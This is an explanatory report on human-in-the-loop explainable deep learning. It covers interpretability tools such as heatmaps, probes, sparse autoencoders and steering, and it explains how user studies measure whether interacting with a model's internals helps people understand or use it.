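# Human-in-the-loop explainable deep learning: how much interaction with a model's internals helps people, and for which needs

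## What people can see and change inside a deep network

Human-in-the-loop explainable deep learning is the study of tools that let people examine a deep neural network and act on what they find. A deep neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These networks sort medical images, recommend films and write chatbot replies, but their engineers often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the wider effort to supply those reasons. "Human-in-the-loop" narrows it to systems in which a person's actions change what the explanation shows, what the model does next, or the model itself.

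The owner of a network can read every number in it, but this helps very little. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the exact mathematics of a trained network, because each unit does simple arithmetic, but they don't know why that arithmetic results in the behavior they see.

### From pixels to a prediction

A small image classifier might sort photographs into zebra, horse and tiger. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness and color of each pixel. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. With inputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 and weights of 2, −3 and 1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.3,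 and the neuron passes 2.3 on to the next layer. The last layer gives one score per animal, say 0.92 for zebra, 0.06 for horse and 0.02 for tiger.

Training sets the weights. For each labeled photograph, the training procedure measures how wrong the scores were, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The weights stay fixed after training, while the values that neurons compute change with each photograph. The list of these values at one layer is that layer's activation. Researchers mostly mean activations and weights when they talk about a model's internals.

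During training, some neurons or combinations of neurons come to respond to patterns that help with the task, which are called learned features. In image classifiers, early layers tend to detect edges and patches of color, and later layers detect larger things such as stripes or hooves. People add labels such as "stripes" afterwards, because the network stores no names for its features, and these labels can be wrong.

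Language models, which predict the next word of a text, work on the same principle but hold a separate activation for each word position. Most use attention to move information between positions. In the unfinished sentence "The zebra drank because it was", an attention layer working at the word "it" might assign 0.7 to "zebra" and spread the remaining 0.3 over the other words, then blend information from those positions in these proportions. The model computes the proportions anew for each sentence, so they are activations rather than trained weights, even though people call them attention weights. Many interfaces display these values, which look readable, but a high value shows only where information came from, not what the information was or whether it affected the prediction.

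A value of 2.3 at a neuron means nothing to a reader until someone works out what tends to produce it and how it affects later parts of the network. For years researchers thought this was hopeless for single neurons. The most famous example of a neuron that responded to unrelated things was one in an image model that activated for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field looked for better units.

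That conclusion is now in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a language model's computation about as compactly as the units that replaced them. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes further, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can be understood. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that larger models need more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The dispute matters less for interface design than it might seem, because people still need either kind of unit translated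 into words or pictures, and some reason to believe the translation.

### Translating the internals

The most common way to make a network's internals visible is the heatmap, a layer of color over a photograph that marks the regions that counted most toward a score, such as a classifier's score for "zebra". One way to make a heatmap is to calculate, for every pixel, how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover the photograph one patch at a time and record how far the score drops. If the color falls on the grass behind the zebra rather than on its flank, the classifier may be relying on the background. Heatmaps are easy to look at, but *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualization tools, noted evidence that some methods for making them give incorrect results.

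A concept score explains a prediction using named concepts instead of image regions. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one such method, the concept activation vector, with stripes and zebras. The researcher gathers images with and without stripes, finds the direction that separates their activations at some layer, and measures how much the zebra score changes when an activation moves a small step in that direction. Other networks are built to first compute a value for each concept on a fixed list (stripes 0.9, hooves 0.8) and then predict the animal from those values.

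A prototype network stores pieces of training images, measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble them, and adds up the similarities to get a score. Its explanation is a set of matched pairs, such as a flank in the new photograph and a similar flank in a training image, with a number for how similar each pair is.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To test whether a chatbot's activations carry information about the user's age, a researcher collects activations from conversations with users whose age group is known and fits one weight for each number in the activation. If **a** is the activation and **w** the list of fitted weights, the probe computes **w** · **a** + b, where b is a constant, and turns the result into a probability. The probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Huang,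 Yeh and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* about software that screens job applicants, where a model may well encode an applicant's demographic group without that information affecting its recommendation.

A probe requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that splits an activation **a** into many features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature i has a nonnegative strength fᵢ and a fixed direction **d**ᵢ. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as **â** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, and its training minimizes ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. One early example split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including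 one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. A person or another language model then studies the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label. Huang and colleagues warn that one concept may split across several features as the number of features grows, which is one reason the labels can mislead.

Some recent tools have a second language model describe an activation in sentences instead of using labels. The sentences are easy to read, but they may include claims that the original computation doesn't support.

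### Five degrees of interaction

All of these translations can be either static displays or something the user works with. The table sorts the possibilities by how far the user's action reaches, again using the zebra classifier as the example.

| Degree | What the user does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | Reads a heatmap of the photograph | Nothing |
| Selection | Asks for the heatmap for "horse" instead of "zebra" | The explanation on the screen |
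| Input test | Paints over the stripes and runs the classifier again | The input, and perhaps the output |
| Internal edit | Sets the concept value for "stripes" from 0.9 to 0 and reruns the same photograph | The computation, for one run |
| Lasting correction | Marks the grass as irrelevant and has the classifier retrained | The weights, and so later predictions |

Strictly speaking, a fixed display has no human in the loop, but it belongs here as the natural baseline for the others. Selection covers filtering, hovering and asking questions in a chat window, as long as the model's computation stays the same.

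Input tests and internal edits are easy to confuse, but the difference matters when deciding whether access to a model's internals is worth having. Painting over an animal's stripes in a photograph also changes its shading and texture, and may produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Setting the model's "stripes" value to zero leaves the photograph unchanged and tests cause and effect, which a probe or heatmap cannot do alone. However, the edit is only as good as the translation from internal values to concepts. If the value labeled "stripes" also carries information about grass, the user removes both and draws the wrong conclusion. An input test needs neither this translation nor access to the internals, so any tool for internal edits should do better than letting people try different inputs.

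People can make the same kind of edit in language models, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats the ability to change concept values as a key advantage of models with built-in concepts. Lasting correction has been studied separately in interactive machine learning, where people improve a model through repeated feedback. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes work in which people give this feedback through explanations, so they can object to the reason for a prediction as well as to the prediction itself.

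Interactions with greater reach are harder to provide. A heatmap can be a saved picture, but an internal edit requires a running model and a tool that can access its internals. Most customers of a commercial chatbot lack this access unless the provider builds it in. *X-SYS* (2026), which proposes an architecture for explanation software, notes that every new kind of interaction requires new capabilities from the underlying system. Greater reach also gives the user more ways to do harm, since poor feedback can make a good classifier worse. Because of these drawbacks, the order of the table does not rank the interactions by quality.

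### How others divide the field

Most published classifications make fewer distinctions than this report does, or classify by purpose. The simplest separates static explanations, which stay the same whatever the user does, from interactive ones. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) further divides the interactive ones by whether the user inspects or corrects them. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) distinguishes feedback that improves the model, changes to the input, and dialogue. These correspond closely to what this report calls lasting correction, input test and selection. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies with users, sorts techniques by their role in a person's process of understanding. Its "selective" and "dialogic" groups would both count mainly as selection here, and its "mutable" group is closest to the input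 test.

None of these schemes has a separate category for the internal edit. The scheme of Huang and colleagues does, since it starts from research on model internals and lists three modes: inspect, steer and edit. But it groups changes to activations and changes to weights under "edit", and it has no category for the input test because it covers only internals. The five degrees combine the two traditions.

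In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications and described seven concepts of interaction, most of which concern its purpose. "Transmission" aims to deliver one complete explanation, usually as a fixed display. "Experience" means managing the user's expectations, "optimal behavior" means helping people act sensibly with a limited understanding, "tool use" means learning about the subject matter from the model, and "embodied action" means joint work between a person and a machine. The other two concepts relate directly to the five degrees. "Dialogue", which includes looking at internals and trying out hypothetical inputs, leaves the system's behavior unchanged, while "control" changes it until the user is satisfied. An internal edit doesn't fit neatly into either concept, because it changes behavior as control does but usually serves understanding, and its effect lasts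 for only one run.

Interfaces described as "interactive" can also allow little interaction. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) classified interfaces by the user's physical or verbal action and found that giving instructions was the most common type, at 37.7 percent. These instructions were often little more than clicking "Next" through a prepared sequence.

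### Who looks inside, and why

Hohman and colleagues divide the audience into three overlapping groups by how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and train networks for a living and want detailed technical controls. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks; they might download a trained network and adapt it to their own problem. Non-experts usually know nothing about deep learning. They range from students to anyone with an AI-powered device.

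A radiologist who reads scans with the help of a classifier fits this scheme badly because they are an expert on the scan but a novice on the network. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) uses a grouping that fits better: AI novices, data experts and AI experts. Any study should probably consider knowledge of the subject separately. Panigrahi et al. (2025) studied interactive explanations with a bird-identification model because people differ far more in what they know about birds than in what they know about everyday objects.

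Auditors are defined by their task, which is to look for bias or other unwanted behavior, rather than by their level of knowledge. In traditional auditing, as Mohseni and colleagues describe it, they feed a system new inputs and review the results without needing to know its design. Newer tools also let them search the system's internals. Designers have served auditors better than lay users, who are the intended users of only three of the eleven interfaces to model internals that Huang and colleagues list.

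People's needs vary at least as much as their knowledge does. A radiologist has to decide whether to accept one prediction, while a manager who will rely on a model for months wants to know how it will behave on new cases. People who talk to a chatbot may want to correct what it has inferred about them, or to notice when its manner changes during a long conversation. A student wants to learn how a language model predicts the next word. A developer wants to repair a faulty classifier, and an auditor may be searching for a behavior that nobody has described in advance. There is no obvious reason the same degree of interaction should suit them all.

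### Tools before tests

Much of this work began in visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for reasoning about data. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2018) developed an influential example, *ActiVis*, at Facebook through design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists. In their illustrative scenario, a user has trained a network to sort questions into six categories. She opens the last hidden layer and sees a grid with neurons as columns and categories as rows, darker where activation is stronger. The network has misclassified many questions about numbers as descriptions, so she adds a few correctly and incorrectly classified examples to the grid and finds that their patterns differ. The misclassified questions often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She only selects what to display in ActiVis, and then trains new models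 with other settings outside it.

Other systems tried to let users repair a network within the tool itself. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (Choo and Liu, 2018) mentions ReVACNN, which let users add and remove neurons while a network was training. Spinner and colleagues' explAIner system let users understand, diagnose and refine a model in one workflow within TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for monitoring networks. Its designers interviewed nine participants, from novices to developers, as they used it.

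Nine people was a respectable size for a user study at the time. Hohman and colleagues found that builders of such tools commonly offered example scenarios and some ran user studies, but most papers from the AI community contained none. Choo and Liu wrote in the same year that researchers had not fully investigated how to involve people effectively in the analysis or how to fit interaction to different users' needs.

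Interactive tools have since become common. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones in the literature it reviewed. But according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a substantial portion of user studies still show participants static screenshots, prepared texts or mock-ups. Such studies can reveal little about what interaction adds. There is even less evidence about editing a model's internals. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) names a study with 190 people as the most comprehensive human evaluation of steering so far. That study tested whether people could perceive the emotion that steering had added to a model's text, but not whether people who steer a model themselves come to understand it better.

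Three open questions need to be considered together: which degree of interaction helps, which need it helps with, and what evidence would show that it helped more than a simpler display or a few well-chosen inputs.

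## How to tell whether interaction helped

Studies of explanation tools usually claim either that users understood the model better or that they did better at their task. Showing better understanding requires a test that people could fail, such as predicting the model's output on new cases, while showing better performance requires results from a task that someone actually wants done. Neither claim supports the other. A radiologist might know where a classifier goes wrong and still accept its errors at the end of a long shift, or might make better decisions because the explanation slowed them down, without learning anything about the classifier. To show that *interaction* produced the gain, a researcher also needs a comparison group that gets the same information but can't interact with it.

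### What to measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, for example doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simplified task that lay participants can do in place of experts. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation with a formal measure, such as the number of features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. Most tools for editing a network's internals have not been validated this way, so they need application-grounded or human-grounded evaluation.

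Within those two levels, researchers use at least seven outcomes, and a good score on any of them can mislead.

| Outcome | Usual measurement | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how helpful or pleasant the tool was | People learned nothing |
| Felt understanding | Agreement with "I understand how the AI works" | The understanding is wrong |
| Simulation accuracy | Share of new cases where a person predicts the model's output | People know the subject, not the model |
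| Calibration error | Distance between ratings and a reference value | The reference value is poor |
| Decision accuracy | Share of correct final decisions | People copied a model that is usually right |
| Over-reliance | Share of the model's wrong outputs that people accept | People distrust everything |
| Model improvement | Accuracy of the corrected model on unseen cases | Any extra training would have helped as much |

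Ratings of satisfaction and felt understanding are easy to collect and are legitimate evidence of how an interface comes across, but they can't show what people learned. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations are effective at improving people's sense of understanding, while only about half of the papers that tested for greater trust found it. Researchers still rely on such ratings. For example, in an experiment described in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text from a language model to visual explanations raised perceived understanding and perceived trust.

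Tests of simulation accuracy are harder for participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish forward simulation, where a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output, from counterfactual simulation, where the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one. Someone who has spent ten minutes painting over zebra stripes in an interactive tool has been practicing counterfactual simulation, so a forward test alone may miss what they learned. Sometimes neither test fits, and *Conversational Explanations* (2025) instead had participants choose the most accurate of three classifiers.

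Calibration error suits questions with a numerical answer. If a person gives ratings rᵢ for n items, and the reference values are tᵢ, the root-mean-square form is

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − tᵢ)² ]

Suppose someone estimates that a classifier is right on 90 percent of zebra photographs, 80 percent of horses and 60 percent of tigers, when the true figures are 80, 80 and 90. The errors are 10, 0 and −30 points, so E = √(1000/3), or about 18 points. Squaring the errors keeps overestimates and underestimates from canceling out and gives large errors extra weight. An inaccurate reference makes E misleading. If the values tᵢ come from a linear probe, a low E means that people agree with the probe, which may be wrong.

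Over-reliance is hard to measure when a model makes few mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that when a model is nearly perfect, users who believe everything are right most of the time, and every explanation seems to work. Researchers therefore often choose cases so that the model errs more often than it would in practice. They should also count how often people reject correct outputs, since a tool that made people distrust every output would reduce over-reliance to zero.

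When interaction is meant to correct a model lastingly, the corrected model is one of the outcomes to measure. In *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2020) note that a better result might come from a stronger algorithm, the user's expertise, or the interaction between the two. Comparing the corrected model with one that had the same extra training but no feedback would help narrow down the cause. Improving the model can also conflict with gaining insight. Boukhelifa and colleagues mention agronomists who, while building models of biological processes with an interactive tool, sometimes gave up accuracy for simpler formulas that they could interpret. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the aim was insight or a better model.

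### How the easy measures mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and two colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments that tested the same kinds of explanation in different ways. In both, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It justified each answer either with four similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a convenient stand-in for the real one. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

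People preferred different explanations in the two experiments. Those predicting the AI's output preferred the example plates (62 percent) and trusted them more, while those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists (63 percent) and trusted those more. In the prediction task, people were right 64 percent of the time with either explanation. In the decision task, when the AI was wrong, people were right 63 percent of the time with example plates but only 48 percent with ingredient lists, even though they preferred the lists.

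An overall score would have hidden this. If the model is right on a share p of cases, a person's decision accuracy is

A = p · A(model right) + (1 − p) · A(model wrong)

The AI was right on 75 percent of the plates, so overall accuracy was about 74 percent with example plates (0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63) and 73 percent with ingredient lists (0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48). Because each question had only two possible answers, over-reliance is 1 − A(model wrong), or 37 percent with example plates and 52 percent with ingredient lists. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75 percent, so the explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI alone.

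Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoid mental effort when they can. A prediction task forces them to study the explanation, but they can skip it when making a decision. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people talked through their reasoning while making decisions, and eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the prediction task. Asking users to think aloud, a standard way of observing them, may therefore change what they do. But the prediction and decision experiments differed in more than the question, since the prediction task also displayed each plate's true fat content. The two experiments show that a prediction test can miss what happens in real decisions, but not that it usually does.

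Felt understanding has a different weakness. People think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and four colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion, in a study included in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021). Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, colored to show how much each entry raised or lowered a model's predicted risk of default. They could sort the table, load other requests and try out invented ones, so the interface offered both selection and input tests.

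On a seven-point scale, the 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, 4.75 after exploring them, and 3.64 after taking a test and seeing their results. They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A separate group of 40, who worked with a moderator present, did only slightly better, averaging 2.85. Part of the drop in ratings is unsurprising, since most people would lower their rating after a poor mark, but a study without a test would have reported only the rise to 4.75.

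Ratings are informative under some conditions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heatmaps that marked, with varying accuracy, the part of the curve that decided the answer. Ratings correlated with how well people predicted the AI only when the heatmap was fully correct, and even then the correlations were modest, between 0.28 and 0.43. With poorer heatmaps, where a warning would have been most useful, ratings were almost unrelated to how well people predicted the AI.

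Baer and colleagues also found that simulation accuracy is a limited measure of understanding. Of the 23 people with fully correct heatmaps who predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's answers, 11 could not name the rule it followed. Some may have had trouble putting the rule into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning how the AI decided.

### Checking the explanation before testing people

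Researchers need to check that an explanation is faithful before they can interpret what users do with it. In the experiment with curves, average simulation accuracy was 69 percent when the heatmap exactly covered the part that mattered. Accuracy fell to 54 percent when the overlap was 70 percent, and to 52.5 percent, barely better than guessing, when it was 55 percent. If researchers saw such low accuracy with a heatmap of unknown quality, they could not tell whether people had misread a good explanation or correctly read a bad one.

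Wrong explanations are more dangerous when they persuade people than when they confuse them. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports an experiment in which 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Misleading explanations led them to trust a model that experts found untrustworthy when they could see how it really worked. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Measuring success by trust would therefore have favored the misleading explanations.

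Researchers commonly check an explanation in two ways. They can remove or alter the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes as it should. They can also construct data in which they know which part matters, and measure how well the explanation matches it. Baer and colleagues note that the two methods sometimes disagree about the same explanation, and that a model may solve constructed data in a way the data's designers didn't intend.

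An interactive tool needs more checking than a static picture because its explanation has to hold in every state a user can reach. If users can edit the model's internals, this means testing whether setting "stripes" to zero removes only information about stripes, without also removing, for example, information about grass.

### What to compare the tool with

A good comparison rules out a specific alternative reason for the result. The most basic comparison is with a group that gets the model's output but no explanation. In the food experiment, people scored 46 percent without AI, 68 percent with recommendations alone and 74 percent with explanations added. Without the middle group, readers might have credited the explanations with the whole 28-point gain, when 22 points came from the recommendations.

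To isolate the effect of interaction, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same content in a fixed display. This is easy to get wrong because interactive tools tend to contain more. If one group can call up heatmaps for zebra, horse and tiger while the other sees only the one for zebra, the extra heatmaps may account for any difference. The second group could instead see all three, or each member could watch a recording of what someone in the first group chose to look at, so that both people see the same things but only one decides what to see. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared interactive explanations with static ones and measured three outcomes separately: the joint performance of person and model, how often people agreed with the model, and how useful they found the explanation. A study that lets people edit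 a model's internals also needs a comparison group that can only try different inputs.

People also tend to spend longer with interactive tools. In the study of *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), an interactive tool for explaining algorithmic decisions, participants spent slightly more time with it than with the alternative, though the difference was not statistically significant. They used the extra time partly to learn the interface and partly out of curiosity. In Chromik's study, the moderated group explored the loan table for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 for the online group, and its predictions were closer to the model's. Giving both groups equal time ensures that neither learns more just by studying longer, but it may also remove a real advantage if a tool helps because people want to keep using it. It is probably fairest to report results both with a fixed time and with as much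 time as people choose to take.

People can score well on simulation accuracy by using prior intuition, even if the explanation didn't help them. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of animal photographs, a person who correctly names each animal and ignores the explanation will predict the classifier's output 90 percent of the time. Researchers can address this by collecting predictions before they show the explanation and by including plenty of cases that the model gets wrong. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using curves that people have no intuitions about, though this made the task somewhat less realistic.

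People may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics by recommending moves. One group got no explanation, one got "placebic" explanations with no useful content ("This move is the most advantageous"), and one got informative explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In a later test without help, the average score was 0.129 after informative explanations and 0.102 after placebic ones, on a scale where quick solutions with few wrong moves score higher.

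That result supports testing people as well as surveying them, though it is weaker than it looks. The group without explanations scored 0.110, not significantly different from the informative group. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded unfinished attempts and those with more than ten mistakes, which removed many of the worst performances, and the explanations may have affected those. They expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanations, but the results did not support this. Other experiments have found that empty explanations can affect trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one on a recommender of healthy choices, where empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones did.

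A better placebo is an explanation generated for a different case, which matches the real one in length, tone and format. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this method, and accuracy was 45 percent with no written explanation, 46 percent with mismatched explanations and 48 percent with real ones. These differences were not reliable.

Studies of interaction probably need a placebo control. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes customization bias, in which people over-trust an AI because they mistake its output for a reflection of their own input. A slider that steers the model in a random direction would give participants a similar sense of control without giving them useful information. If they became as confident as people with a working slider, confidence would not be evidence of understanding in either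 group.

### How much improvement was possible

A gain of three points is hard to judge without knowing how many points were available. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) address this with decision theory, describing a task by the actions a person can take, the facts the person doesn't know, and a score for each combination of the two. For example, a doctor has to decide whether to do a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each fact occurs with each piece of evidence and always takes the action with the best expected score.

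Let R(X) be the ideal decision-maker's expected score given the details of each case, and R(∅) the score from base rates alone. Let R(H) be the score when the ideal decision-maker sees only the decisions that people made without the explanation. This gives three quantities:

- The **theoretical value** is R(X) − R(∅), the most that information about individual cases could add.
- The **human-complementary value** is R(X) − R(H), the part of that information which people's unaided decisions don't already contain.
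- The **behavioral value** is the difference between people's average scores with and without the explanation, when the researcher assigns it at random.

Researchers can estimate the first before recruiting anyone and the second from a pilot group that never sees the explanation, so only the third requires a full experiment.

In this framework, an explanation that software computes from the case and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who could have worked out the same thing. If it helps people, it must do so by helping them use information they already had. The proof assumes a question about a case, such as whether a patient is ill, and doesn't obviously extend to questions about the model itself, such as whether its training data included toxic comments. For questions about the model, its internals may contain evidence that a single input and output lack, which is one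 of the better theoretical arguments for examining them.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with a model's help. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 points, similar example reviews by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7. People's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for help. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Almost none of those explanations contained useful information that people's own decisions lacked.

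The framework gives a plausible reason why explanations helped in one task and failed in the other, but only in hindsight. Predicting the results of new experiments would be a stronger test. The ranges of uncertainty for real and random heatmaps overlap widely, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words the model used. People can evidently make better decisions without a faithful explanation, but they need one to learn how the model works.

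In a hypothetical example, a model chooses between two answers and is right 70 percent of the time. An ideal reader of its explanation would catch enough mistakes to reach 85 percent, but participants who see the explanation reach only 73 percent. They gain 3 points over simply accepting the model's answer, a fifth of the possible 15. The explanation contains useful information that people mostly fail to extract, so a better display or some training might help. If the ideal reader could reach only 74 percent, redesigning the interface would be a waste of effort.

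The behavioral value depends on how similar people perform without the explanation, so it is not the same as those 3 points. If they also reach 73 percent, the explanation had no effect. If they reach only 68 percent because they overrule the model when it is right, the explanation added 5 points.

### How many participants a study needs

Two groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the tool does nothing. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would find with a stated probability. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is approximately

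2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. With 30 people per group, the result is 2.8 × √(2/30), or about 0.72 SD. With 100 per group it is about 0.40 SD.

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 17 points, these studies could detect differences of about 12 and 7 points. A true difference of 3 points would need roughly 500 people in each group. This is a serious problem for research on interaction, because a good fixed display may already provide most of the benefit, and interaction is likely to add little.

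Baer and colleagues planned for groups of 50 and an SD of 17.3 points. With a one-sided test, which needs a smaller multiplier of about 2.5, they calculated that they could detect a difference of 8.6 points. Scores varied more than they had assumed, with an SD of 23.7 points in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with heatmaps that overlapped the right region by 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. They correctly called this comparison inconclusive. To conclude that a difference is negligible, researchers need a second test that rules out effects large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues set that limit at 10 points, and could rule out a loss that large between the two least accurate heatmaps but not between the two most accurate.

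Finding out which people benefit takes even more participants. Suppose 100 people use an interactive tool, 100 use a fixed display, and each group is half novices and half experts. The smallest detectable difference between the novices' benefit and the experts' benefit is 2.8 × SD × √(4/50), or about 0.79 SD, twice the figure for the overall benefit. Researchers can recruit fewer people by having everyone use both versions, which removes much of the variation between people. This works well for comparing decisions on separate cases, but less well for measuring learning, because participants bring what they learned from the first version to the second.

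## Asking a model questions instead of reading a report

A loan officer who will work with a model for months needs to predict how it will treat future applicants. The officer can learn this by reading a full account of several past predictions, or by asking questions about them, such as which facts about an applicant counted most or what would have changed the result. Asking such questions is a form of selection. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that even user-centered research still mostly studies explanations as charts, highlights and summary panels, rather than as something a person and a system build together in conversation.

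### How a system answers questions about a model

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people type questions about a model. A doctor studying a diabetes classifier might ask how the predicted risk for men over twenty would change if their glucose were ten units lower. A language model translates the question into a short program that selects the men over twenty, subtracts ten from their glucose, and recomputes the risk. The software runs this program on the classifier and puts the result into a prewritten sentence, so the language model never supplies the numbers. When someone asks which factors matter, the system tries several explanation methods and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness check. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model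 similarly picks from a fixed set of explanation methods, and ordinary code runs the one it picked.

TalkToModel's weak point is translating the user's question into a program. On test questions that crowd workers had reworded, its best translator produced exactly the right program 64 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. An incorrect program may still run, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question from the one they asked.

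Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning each answered five questions with one tool and five with the other. Of the questions they completed, the healthcare workers got 92 percent right with TalkToModel and 66 percent with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. But TalkToModel could look up the answers to these questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one particular patient, and participants had the tool in front of them throughout. Slack and colleagues showed that people can find facts about a model quickly through conversation, but they did not show that people could predict the model's behavior afterwards.

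### The same explanations, all at once or on request

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) did test whether people could predict a model's output. They recruited 200 lay users to learn about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and investment results. One group read a report with all the available explanations of each prediction. The other group clicked questions in a list and read the answers one at a time in a chat window. Nobody typed questions, so the software could not misunderstand them.

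Users could ask which attributes mattered most and least, and how much each one counted. They could also ask what would reverse the prediction, what would keep it the same, what would happen if a single attribute changed, and how an attribute's values were spread across the dataset.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants predicted the model's output for several people without seeing any explanations, which measured their intuition. In the second, the learning phase, they guessed the output for a person, saw the real output, and explored the explanations in their group's format. They then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted. In the third, the final test, they predicted the outputs for the people from the first phase again, without help.

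Some cases are harder to predict than others, so Mindlin and colleagues scored the tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives each participant an ability θ and each case a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A participant whose ability equals a case's difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher is right 73 percent of the time. The researcher finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers. The method is most useful when participants answer different cases. If they all answer the same ones, its simplest version ranks them the same way as a count of correct answers.

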